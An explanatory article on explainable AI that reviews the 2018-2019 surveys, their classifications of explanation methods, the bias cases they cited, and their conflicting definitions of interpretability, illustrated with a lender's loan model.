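# Explainable AI: what the reviews of 2018 and 2019 found, and what explaining a black-box model is for

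## Black-box models and why people ask for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It mostly concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a decision procedure from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. In 2018 and 2019, a handful of long reviews gave the field its vocabulary, classifications of methods and list of unsolved problems. Researchers disagree about what to do with a model that nobody can follow. Some build a separate procedure to explain it after training, some would replace it with a model that people can understand directly, and some start with who is asking for an explanation and what they want to know.

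A lender might use a model to decide on loan applications. The model receives a few facts about each applicant, called features, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and missed payments, and outputs either "approve" or "refuse". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define a model as a function from features to outputs, which a learning procedure constructs from a training set of past cases with known outcomes. For the lender, those cases are old loans, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid. To measure the finished model's accuracy, the lender runs it on other old loans that the lender kept out of the training, and counts how often the prediction matches what happened. Accuracy doesn't show how the model arrives at its predictions, which an applicant who has been turned down would like to know.

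The answer is easy to give for some models. If the lender's model were a list of five rules, a clerk could find the rule that applied and read it out. A neural network has no such list. It consists of layers of small arithmetic units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, until the outputs fit the examples. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier with about 5×10^7 learned parameters, which performs about 10^10 operations to classify a single image. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all of this. At one per second without a break, reading the parameters would take about 19 months, and checking the operations for one image would take more than 300 years. Gilpin and colleagues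 grant that revealing all of it would be a perfectly complete explanation. No person could use it, which is why researchers call such a network a black box although nothing in it is hidden. A lender's model would usually be far smaller than ResNet, but even a few hundred decision trees that vote on each application are too much for a person to follow.

"Black box" can also mean a model that is kept secret, as when a lender declines to show its model to anyone, and the two meanings are often confused. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, distinguish complexity, which makes errors hard to find, from proprietary secrecy, which prevents outsiders from checking a model's calculations at all. Either can occur without the other. The five-rule list is a black box to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret, and publishing ResNet's parameters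 does not make ResNet any easier to follow. Ending secrecy requires no research, only that the owner disclose the model, willingly or because a law or a court requires it. Most XAI research works on the problem of complexity, which disclosure does not solve.

The refused applicant wants a local explanation, which gives the reasons for one decision, such as two missed payments last year that outweighed a good income. The lender's regulator wants a global explanation, which describes how the model treats everybody. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when a person can follow its whole logic to all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable when a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. A local explanation is usually easier to produce, but it may not reveal a wider pattern. If the model marks down everyone from one part of town, one applicant's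 explanation may mention the address without indicating that others there are marked down too.

### From written rules to learned ones

Early AI systems had little or none of this problem. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s followed rules that people had written. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show which rules had contributed to a diagnosis, so a doctor who doubted the diagnosis could dispute a specific rule.

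A neural network that has learned from data contains no explicit rules, so in the 1990s researchers tried to extract some. Gilpin and colleagues describe two kinds of method. Decompositional methods derive rules from the units inside the network. One, called KT, works layer by layer, finds the threshold at which each unit responds and writes it as an if-then rule. It then merges the rules until they refer only to the original inputs. The effort grows exponentially, so the method is impractical for deep networks. Pedagogical methods ignore the internal units and look for rules that map the network's inputs directly to its outputs. Later work extended the decompositional approach to deep networks. One such method, DeepRED, produces decision trees that stay close to the original network. The trees can be quite large, though, and a tree too large to read is no easier to understand than the network.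 Computing the trees also takes a lot of time and memory.

### The cases behind the demand

To argue that explanations are needed, the reviews relied largely on cases in which automated decisions had gone wrong. These cases are worth checking because they do not all support the same conclusion and other authors have repeated them many times.

The oldest case concerns St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a program screened applicants for places to study medicine, not job applicants as Guidotti and colleagues say. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives the details. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to save work and to remove inconsistencies in how candidates were chosen for interview. He studied his colleagues' choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979,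 its gradings correlated at 90 to 95 per cent with those of the selection panel. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and it lowered the scores of women and ethnic minority candidates. As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the school later accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School*.

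The program was a black box only because hardly anyone had looked inside it. A colleague had written it, and the staff could have asked him what it contained. Many didn't know, and those who did failed to report the bias. Lowry and Macpherson also stress that the program introduced no new bias but reflected what the panel had already been doing. Guidotti and colleagues concede that this kind of discrimination does not require a black box. As a remedy, the commission said that everyone who takes part in selection has a responsibility to find out what the program contains.

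The subject became famous through COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that courts and probation services in the United States use to estimate the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the figures for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score.

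Guidotti and colleagues and Gilpin and colleagues both report the bias as an established finding, but it was disputed from the start. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion, arguing that the score predicts equally well for both groups. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants went on to reoffend.

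Both sets of figures are correct, because the two groups reoffended at different rates in these data, 51 and 39 per cent. If *p* is a group's rate of reoffending, *v* is the share of its higher-scored members who reoffend, and *m* is the share of its reoffenders whom the score misses, then the share of its non-reoffenders who get a high score is *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−*v*)/*v* × (1−*m*). If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, this share must be larger in the group with the larger *p*. Which of these quantities ought to be equal is a question about fairness, and an explanation of the model would not answer it.

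ProPublica also made a claim that depends on what is inside the model. It fitted a regression and found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues challenged this by trying to reconstruct the formula. According to the vendor's documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which age enters linearly. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, should form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, the lowest general score falls by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, by 0.032 per year from then to 50 and by 0.021 per year after that. Rudin and colleagues found that, after subtracting this age component, COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

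Rudin and colleagues fault ProPublica for having assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published table actually sorts defendants into age bands (under 25, over 45 and those in between), though bands that wide correct only coarsely for a curve that falls fastest among the young. The objection also doesn't affect the gap between 45 and 23 per cent, which is a plain count. Rudin and colleagues do point out that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by the same measure. They admit that they cannot verify their reconstruction, because only the vendor has the formula.

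Even the number of inputs is contested. Rudin and colleagues put it at 137 and call the model complicated. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier paper that used the same number, equivant insists that the risk score has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 serve a separate assessment of defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues' own breakdown lists 40 questionnaire items behind the two recidivism scores. Whichever count is right, a patient reader could understand COMPAS if it were published, so the problem is mostly secrecy. Rudin and colleagues also note that COMPAS is not a product of modern machine learning.

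In a study of 500,000 credit records, 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the bureaus Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. A difference that large can mean tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. Guidotti and colleagues, who cite the study, infer that the scoring systems are either biased in undisclosed ways or highly arbitrary. The bureaus may also have held different records on the same person, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without access to the models and the data.

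The third famous case is about complexity, and it probably never happened. In Guidotti and colleagues' account, the military trained a classifier to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. It did well in testing but badly in the field, because the enemy tanks had been photographed under overcast skies and the friendly ones in sunshine, and the classifier had learned to distinguish the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects versions of this story going back decades and finds that they disagree on nearly everything, including the decade, the army, whether the comparison was with other tanks or with empty forest, and which photographs were sunny. No version leads to a primary source. The citations stop at recent retellings, often one that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992 and called a "legend". A second inquiry, *Detecting Tanks*, ruled out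 a promising candidate for the original study because the story was already in print by the time of that study.

Laveen Kanal and a colleague did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but by Kanal's account it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and the preprocessing they described removes absolute brightness. The most likely source of the story is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled suggesting, after a talk at about that time, that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

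Guidotti and colleagues give the tank example alongside a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The wolf and husky classifier did exist, but researchers introducing the explanation method LIME trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

Better evidence is available, though it is less dramatic. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. That classifier was not a neural network, and a network given the same task used the right parts of the picture. Guidotti and colleagues report experiments in which changing an image too slightly for a person to see made a deep network relabel it, and others in which networks classified meaningless patterns with 99.99 per cent confidence. Results like these support the worry that a model can score well for reasons nobody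 would accept. The St George's and COMPAS cases, which had consequences for real people, mainly support a demand for disclosure, which would have helped a great deal in both cases without any new explanation technique.

### The growth of the literature

Many researchers took up the harder problem anyway. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues searched the publication database Scopus on 10 December 2019 for works whose title, abstract or keywords contained "XAI", "explainable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable artificial intelligence". Their chart of the results covers 2012 to 2019, with a scale that goes up to 200 works. They see a latent need for interpretable models throughout the period, and say that interest in explanation techniques began to spread across the research community in 2017.

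The count measures use of these phrases as much as research activity, since it would miss a paper on rule extraction that used none of them. But the timing fits other events. LIME appeared in 2016, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called XAI, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, with its disputed clauses on automated decisions, took effect in May 2018. By the end of 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had about 400 contributions to sort.

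## What the reviews of 2018 and 2019 covered and how they sorted the methods

Each review had a different scope. Guidotti and colleagues, whose survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in August 2018, looked only at classifiers, which are models that choose between labels such as "approve" and "refuse". They considered tables, images and text, and knew of no work on explaining models for other kinds of data. Gilpin and colleagues thought the literature was already too large to review in full, so they concentrated on deep neural networks (networks with many layers). For other subfields they relied on existing reviews, including Guidotti and colleagues'. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, by Adadi and Berrada, was published in September 2018 as an introduction for researchers and practitioners, with an overview of approaches, trends and likely directions of research.

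Abdul and colleagues (2018) approached the subject from human-computer interaction and chose their papers through a keyword search. According to Gilpin and colleagues, the search used variations of words such as "interpretable", "intelligible", "scrutable" and "black box", and found 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cited them. Abdul and colleagues then used the citations to find groups of authors who read each other's work, and identified 28 clusters and nine research communities. Machine-learning researchers who explain classifiers formed only one of the nine. Others worked on teaching software, causality, psychological theories of explanation, or ambient computing, which is built into everyday surroundings. The largest and most central network formed around intelligent and ambient systems. Gilpin and colleagues admit that this search found branches of psychology and social science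 that their own analysis had not connected to the subject. The classifications that later writers repeat come mostly from the machine-learning community, so they sort techniques and largely leave out the people who use them.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted the roughly 400 contributions they reviewed into two classifications, one for machine learning in general and one for deep learning. In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (2019), Murdoch and colleagues categorized methods and also offered criteria for choosing one.

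Applying these schemes to a single method shows how they compare. Suppose the lender has a neural network and wants to know how it treats applicants in general. An analyst runs thousands of applications through the network, records its decisions, and fits a decision tree to them. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether income exceeds some amount, that ends in an answer. The network still makes the decisions, and the lender shows people the tree. The tree is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the network, and it is a post-hoc explanation because the analyst makes it after the network has been trained.

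### Guidotti and colleagues' four problems

Guidotti and colleagues sort methods first by the problem each one solves. In their notation, b is the black box, D is a set of records with known outcomes, and x is one record, such as a loan application. Each problem is to find a function that turns some of these into something a person can understand.

| Problem | Formal statement | What comes out | Works listed |
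|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | f(b, D) = c_g | A readable model that imitates the whole black box | 23 |
| Outcome explanation | f(b, D) = c_l, then ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e | An explanation e of the output for x | 7 |
| Inspection | f(b, D) = v | A chart or other representation of the black box's behaviour | 13 |
| Transparent design | L_c(D) = c | A readable model, with no black box | 12 |

The lender's tree solves the model explanation problem. A solution requires a readable model, c_g (g for "global"), that can mimic b, and a function, ε_g, that uses c_g to produce a set of explanations people can understand. With a tree, producing the explanations is trivial because the tree itself is the explanation.

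Trepan, a method from 1996, builds trees of this kind. Ordinary tree-fitting runs short of data towards the bottom of the tree, where each question applies to only a few of the original records. Trepan generates more records and labels them with the network, so that even the lowest questions are based on many records. Guidotti and colleagues call the general procedure reverse engineering. They point out that Trepan's inventors presented it as a way to explain neural networks, but that it would work on any black box because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

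Outcome explanation requires much less, since the readable model c_l ("l" for local) only has to account for one output. LIME, the best-known example, generates random variations on the applicant's record and runs the black box on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, counting variations more heavily the closer they are to the original record. The weights in the sum indicate which features counted for or against this applicant. The formal definition does not quite fit LIME, because read literally it has c_l built from b and D before anyone has specified an applicant, whereas LIME fits a new model around each one.

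Inspection describes how the black box behaves without producing a second model that could make predictions. A typical result is a partial dependence plot. The analyst varies one feature, such as income, and charts how the black box's average output changes. The average can mislead if a higher income helps some applicants and makes no difference to others, so a refinement called individual conditional expectation draws a separate line for each applicant.

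Transparent design is the only problem whose definition does not contain the black box b. The learning procedure L_c produces a readable model c directly from the data, such as a short list of if-then rules, and the lender makes its decisions with that model. The mathematical difference from model explanation is small, since both produce a readable model, which could be the same kind of tree. The difference matters a great deal to a rejected applicant, because a tree from L_c contains the rule that turned her down, whereas a surrogate tree only approximates it.

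The counts in the table come from the preprint's list of works by problem. The 23 works under model explanation include an older survey and a comparison of other people's methods, and omit one method, CCM, that the text describes. Removing those two and adding CCM gives 22 methods. More than half of these date from before 2010, while all seven works on outcome explanation appeared in 2015 or later. The larger count for model explanation therefore reflects the long history of rule and tree extraction and is weak evidence of what researchers wanted by 2018. Guidotti and colleagues observe that the local approach was becoming the most studied.

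Of the 22 methods, nine explain collections of decision trees, eight explain older, shallow neural networks, two explain support vector machines (classifiers that draw a boundary between classes), and three are claimed to work on any model. None is specific to deep networks, whereas five of the seven outcome explanation methods are, and those five work on images or text. It looks as if researchers mostly gave up on imitating a whole model once models became deep, and settled for explaining one output at a time. That trend is probably real, though the table exaggerates it by leaving out DeepRED, which fits trees to deep networks. A refused loan applicant had few options, because only two of the seven outcome explanation methods, LIME and a rule-based one called MES, could handle a loan application.

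Some of the placements are hard to defend. TreeView is under inspection, although it produces a surrogate decision tree that approximates a deep network, which sounds like model explanation. Integrated Gradients, which credits a network's prediction to the features of its input, is also under inspection, while Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that led to a prediction, is under outcome explanation. Model explanation includes a method that finds how to change a rejected case so that a random forest would accept it. Later writers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation, and a refused applicant would find it useful because it is about her own case rather than the whole model.

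Besides the problem, Guidotti and colleagues record the form of the explanation, the kind of black box it works on and the kind of data it needs. These labels capture some of what the four problems miss. The problem label for the lender's tree shows that the tree is global and imitates something else, but not whether it was built from the network's internal units or only from its answers. A reader has to check a separate column, marked "General", to find that out.

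### Accuracy and fidelity

Guidotti and colleagues measure both a surrogate's accuracy, which is how well its predictions match the real outcomes, and its fidelity, which is how well they match the black box's predictions. The calculation is the same for both. In its simplest form, fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the black box give the same answer.

Suppose the lender tests its network on 100 old loans, each either repaid or not. The network predicts 90 correctly. The surrogate tree matches the network's prediction on 92, so its fidelity is 92 per cent. The tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 82 to 98 per cent.

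There are only two possible answers, so on each of the 8 loans where the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let k be the number of these loans that the network got wrong. The tree gets those k right and the other 8 − k wrong. The network made 90 correct predictions and 10 mistakes, so the tree makes 90 + k − (8 − k), or 82 + 2k, correct predictions. Its score can range from 82, if the network was right on all 8, to 98, if the network was wrong on all 8. If the disagreements were no more common among the network's mistakes than elsewhere, k would average 0.8 and the tree would score about 84.

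A tree that scored 98 would predict better than the network, and the lender should consider using it for the decisions. It would explain the network no better than a tree that scored 82, because each tree disagrees with the network on 8 loans and gives those applicants reasons for a decision the network did not make.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity and be nearly useless. If the network approves 92 of the 100 applicants, a decision tree with no branches that approves everybody agrees with it 92 times. That tree explains none of the 8 refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to ask about. Guidotti and colleagues also allow other measures, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's refusals that a surrogate finds with the share of its own refusals that match the network's. The tree's F1 score for refusals would be zero.

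Even so, most kinds of explanation don't come with a numerical measure. Gilpin and colleagues find surrogates attractive because an analyst can measure both how complex they are and how closely they follow the original model, then compare methods on both measures together. A decision tree with twice as many questions should have higher fidelity to justify the added complexity.

### Other ways to sort the same methods

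Gilpin and colleagues sort methods by what they explain. Explanations of processing describe how a network gets from an input to an output, which they compare to a trace of a running program. Explanations of representation describe what information the network holds, as one might describe a program's data structures. The third class, explanation-producing systems, consists of networks designed from the start to be easier to explain.

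The processing category includes surrogate models, rule extraction and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. One way to make a saliency map is to cover parts of the image one at a time and see when the output changes.

A network's billions of operations pass through far fewer components, which researchers studying representation can examine. ResNet, an image classifier, has about 100 layers, each with between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel. Researchers can study a whole layer, for instance by reusing its output for a different task. One group found that an inner layer of a network trained to recognise objects also helped to tell bird species apart. They can also study a single unit, as in network dissection, which measures how well each unit picks out a labelled concept such as an object, a texture or a colour. Or they can look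 for a direction, a combination of many units, that corresponds to a concept people recognise. To test whether this last method could detect which networks had come to depend on text, researchers trained several networks on images with the class name printed on them, and made the printed name more reliable for some networks than for others.

The explanation-producing class is the most mixed. Some of its networks learn from large collections of human-written explanations to generate a sentence beginning with "because". One such system generates the sentence after the decision and conditions it on that decision, so it is hard to see why the sentence should count as more than a well-written post-hoc explanation. Other networks use attention, a mechanism that weights some parts of the input more heavily than others. The weights can be read as a map of what passed through the network, although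 engineers did not introduce attention to explain anything. Guidotti and colleagues put an attention-based network under outcome explanation, along with the saliency maps that Gilpin and colleagues put under processing.

Gilpin and colleagues' scheme classes the lender's tree as an explanation of processing. This makes it clearer than Guidotti and colleagues' scheme does that the tree doesn't show what the network represents internally. A network might contain a unit that responds to applicants from one part of town, based on other features that indicate their address, while the tree reproduces most of the network's decisions without a branch that tests location. Gilpin and colleagues describe some explanations of processing as "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes". However, their scheme puts a tree for the whole network in the same class as a saliency map for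 one image, so it doesn't separate global explanations from local ones.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin with the model. Either it is transparent, meaning that people can understand it as it stands, or it needs a post-hoc explanation. They distinguish three levels of transparency, each of which includes the ones below it:

- A simulatable model is simple enough for a person to work through as a whole. A list of five rules qualifies, and so does a neural network with a single unit, but a list of a thousand rules does not.
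- A decomposable model has inputs, parameters and calculations that a person can understand one by one. The thousand rules may pass this test, provided that they refer to things like income and not to some obscure combination of features.
- An algorithmically transparent model is open to full mathematical analysis. A linear model, which adds up weighted features, meets this condition, and deep networks do not.

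The lowest level is the least clear. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as understanding how the model gets from input to output. Yet they exclude deep networks because nobody can survey all the possible settings of the weights, so training has to search for a good one by approximation. That reason applies only to training, since a finished network's arithmetic is as exact as a linear model's.

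Post-hoc explanations come in six kinds. Text explanations give a model's reasons in words, visual explanations chart its behaviour, and local explanations account for a limited part of that behaviour. Explanations by example present similar past cases, such as earlier loan applications. Explanations by simplification use a simpler model of the whole, and feature relevance, also called feature attribution, scores each feature's effect on the output. These kinds can overlap because they are defined by different criteria. "Local" refers to how much of the model an explanation covers, "text" to its form, and "simplification" to how it is made. LIME, for example, is local, fits a simpler model and produces feature scores, so it could be placed in three of the six kinds.

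In this scheme, the lender's tree is an explanation by simplification. Decision trees are also a standard example of a transparent model, so one can ask which level of transparency the tree reaches, a useful question that does not arise in the other schemes. Guidotti and colleagues describe a method that cuts its surrogate tree to a depth of 6 to 11 nodes because people can supposedly understand a tree of that size. A full tree 11 nodes deep can have more than a thousand end points. Each path would be readable, which makes the tree decomposable, but hardly anyone could keep the whole tree in mind.

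The division between transparent models and post-hoc explanations is also not absolute. Christoph Molnar notes in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, that post-hoc methods can be applied to models that are already readable. For example, a lender whose model is a list of a thousand rules might want a chart of how income affects its decisions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, can count as transparent or as needing post-hoc explanation, depending on the audience.

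Murdoch and colleagues divide the field in much the same way, but they also give three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the world. Descriptive accuracy is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. Fitting a tree to the lender's network leaves predictive accuracy at 90 per cent, because the network still makes the decisions. The tree's fidelity of 92 per cent is only partial evidence about descriptive accuracy, because a tree can reach the same answers as the network by a different route. For relevancy, a regulator may learn a lot from the whole tree, while an applicant needs only the path that applies to her, and needs that path to match the network. These criteria are better than any of the classifications for identifying what could be wrong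 with an explanation, but they do not distinguish a tree from a saliency map, so someone looking for a method still needs a classification.

### The distinctions that lasted

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field to merge their classifications. By then, Gilpin and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues were among the standard works that other surveys cited. Agreement was still limited, and when Schwalbe and Finzel picked out five especially detailed discussions of what distinguishes one method from another, including Murdoch and colleagues', they found that each covered aspects the other four lacked.

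They also complain that most existing taxonomies are shallow, confined to a subfield, or used only to divide a survey into sections. The last problem probably explains some of the odd placements in Guidotti and colleagues, who devote a section to each problem that methods address and so have to put a paper in one section even if it solves two.

Schwalbe and Finzel call two distinctions well known. Locality separates local explanations from global ones, and portability is whether a method can work without access to the model's internals. Guidotti and colleagues had recorded portability in their "General" column, and the older literature on rule extraction had called portable methods pedagogical. Molnar's *Methods Overview* uses the terms that are now more common, model-agnostic and model-specific. Schwalbe and Finzel also keep the separation of readable models from post-hoc explanations, and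 they call the readable models "inherently interpretable".

Schwalbe and Finzel describe a method by its position on many separate aspects, including locality and portability, instead of assigning it to a single category. They warn that locality and portability cover only a small part of what matters in practice, but even these two sort the surrogate trees better than the earlier schemes did. Trepan's and DeepRED's trees are both global, but only Trepan's is portable, because DeepRED depends on the network's internal units. A lender that buys its network from a vendor and can only send it applications could therefore use Trepan but not DeepRED.

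## What the reviews meant by interpretability and by explanation

Sorting methods in these ways requires judging what people can understand, and the reviews did not agree on how to do that. They sometimes used "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and sometimes as contrasting terms. A lender's model could therefore meet one review's definition and fail another's.

### The definitions and the reasons for them

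Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, adapted a dictionary entry to define interpretability as being able to explain something to a person, or to present it in terms that the person can understand. They argue that it matters because people often cannot state everything they want from a model in a form that a computer can optimise. A lender may want fair decisions, for example, but have an idea of fairness that is too abstract to write into the training procedure. If the lender's system can explain its reasoning, a person can still check whether that reasoning is fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this problem an incompleteness in the formalisation. They distinguish it from uncertainty, which can be quantified, as when an engineer calculates the possible error in a missile's estimated position. They see no need for explanations where mistakes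 have no serious consequences, or where long experience has shown that a system works. Their definition leaves a gap because it relies on the word "explain", and they admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton wrote that people ask for an interpretation when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about in real use. He concluded that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, which he sorted into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation covers whatever else one can learn from it, such as which past cases it treats as similar. When people give reasons for their decisions, they offer only post-hoc interpretations, because nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

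Guidotti and colleagues adopt Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability almost word for word. They define an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that has to be "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". This suits surrogate models, which are useful only if they imitate the black box and people can read them. They treat interpretability and comprehensibility as the same thing, and report that researchers usually approximate it by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. The reader's expertise matters too, as does the time available, since someone deciding on a loan can study a longer explanation than someone facing an imminent disaster. None of the work they reviewed had measured how long people need to understand an explanation.

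Gilpin and colleagues think an explainable model must be both interpretable and complete, because people will want to audit it and question its decisions. In their terms, a description is interpretable if it is simple enough to understand and uses words that mean something to the user. It is complete if it is accurate, and it is more complete if it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "incompleteness" to describe the problem the model is supposed to solve, not the explanation.

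Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer as it stands. Explainability is active and covers any procedure that clarifies how the model works. They drew the distinction because they thought researchers were holding the field back by using the two words interchangeably. They also defined explainability relative to an audience, since the reasons worth giving and their clarity both depend on who receives them. But a few lines later, their glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain something in understandable terms, which is Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition again and makes interpretability active too.

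In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish the explanation a system provides from the interpretation a person forms of it. Explainability is how far the system can clarify the causes of its outputs, while interpretability is how much usable understanding a particular person gains from the available information. They tie interpretability to a particular person because the people around a system have different goals. For example, a loan applicant who learns that her age counted against her can't use that to qualify next year, but she might be able to use it in a discrimination complaint.

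### Where the definitions conflict

Two of the reviews disagree about whether a model can be explainable without being interpretable. Gilpin and colleagues rule this out, writing that explainable models are "interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as the standard case, since they describe post-hoc techniques as ways to turn a non-interpretable model into an explainable one.

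Much of this conflict is over the word "interpretable", which Gilpin and colleagues mostly apply to the description that people receive and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues apply to the model. Both could agree that the lender's neural network is not readable and that its surrogate tree is. They could still disagree about whether an explanation must be accurate. Gilpin and colleagues, like Guidotti and colleagues, require an explanation to match the system, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' final definition requires only "details or reasons" that make the model's functioning clear or easy to understand. A clear account that is wrong in places might meet this definition, though it would fail the other two.

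Tomsett and colleagues disagree with both about what interpretability depends on. They define it by what a person learns from the model or the explanation, so nobody can determine it by inspecting those alone. One advantage of this definition is that researchers could measure interpretability, for instance by testing whether an explanation improves someone's performance at a task.

"Transparency" also has more than one definition. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it on its own. Tomsett and colleagues use the word for how much information a system provides about its workings and training data. A network with published parameters is highly transparent in the second sense but not in the first, and a secret list of five rules is transparent only in the first.

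### Three levels of transparency

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adapted their three levels from Lipton. They illustrate the levels with a model that takes a person's weight, height and age and outputs 1 or 0.

The simulatable version is a short list of rules. If height is over 180, the output is 1. Otherwise, if weight plus age is over 150, the output is also 1. If neither rule applies, it is 0. Someone with a height of 175, a weight of 90 and an age of 65 gets a 1, because 90 + 65 = 155. Anyone can work this out in their head, so the rules pass Lipton's test, which is roughly that a person should be able to go through every calculation in a reasonable time.

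The decomposable version outputs 1 if 1/(1/weight² + log height) is over 5. Each part is ordinary arithmetic on a familiar quantity. With height in centimetres, as the threshold of 180 in the other version implies, the formula stays below 0.6 for anyone taller than 50 centimetres, so the model outputs 0 for practically everybody. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, but it shows that someone can understand every part of a model and still miss what it does.

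The example illustrates algorithmic transparency by showing where the rules came from. In the training data, 95 per cent of the people with output 1 had a height over 180, which led to one rule, and 90 per cent had a weight plus age over 150, which led to the other. This fits Lipton's use of the term, which he applies to the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but deep networks offer no such guarantee. The guarantee would reassure a lender that retrains its model every month.

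The accompanying text instead uses the term for how the model gets from input to output, as does *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). The 2020 paper's example is a model that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. The term applies to this model because its procedure is clear.

Lipton does not nest the levels as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do. He observes that choosing between a linear model and a deep network often means giving up one kind of transparency for another. To match the network's accuracy, the linear model may need features that engineers have combined and transformed until they mean little to anyone. It then keeps its algorithmic transparency but loses decomposability. The nesting even looks doubtful in the rule list above, where the sum of a weight and an age is easy to calculate but hard to interpret.

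Lipton also rejects the idea that some types of model are readable by nature. A long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for one prediction, which in a deep tree is far smaller than the tree itself. Decomposability has a weakness too, because a linear model's weights can change with the choice of features. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

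### Three lenders' models under each definition

Suppose one lender refuses applicants if any of three rules applies to them and approves everyone else. A second does the same with 500 rules, all about ordinary things like income and missed payments. A third uses the neural network from earlier. The first two show applicants and regulators their rules, and the third shows them the surrogate tree, which matches the network on 92 loans out of 100.

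| Definition | Three rules | 500 rules | Network with surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: presentable in understandable terms? | Yes | For one decision, yes; for the whole, doubtful | Yes, through the tree |
| Lipton: simulatable? | Yes | Not as a whole | No |
| Lipton: decomposable? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lipton: algorithmically transparent? | Depends on how the lender found the rules | Depends on how the lender found the rules | No |
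| Guidotti and colleagues: accurate and comprehensible? | Both | Accurate, but very large | Tree comprehensible, accurate for 92 per cent |
| Gilpin and colleagues: interpretable and complete? | Both | Complete, hardly interpretable | Interpretable, incomplete |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: interpretable as it stands? | Yes | Partly: decomposable, not simulatable | No, but explainable |
| Tomsett and colleagues: what can a refused applicant learn and use? | The rule that refused her | The rule that refused her | A probable reason, possibly the wrong one |
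| Do the verdicts agree? | Yes, apart from training | No | No |

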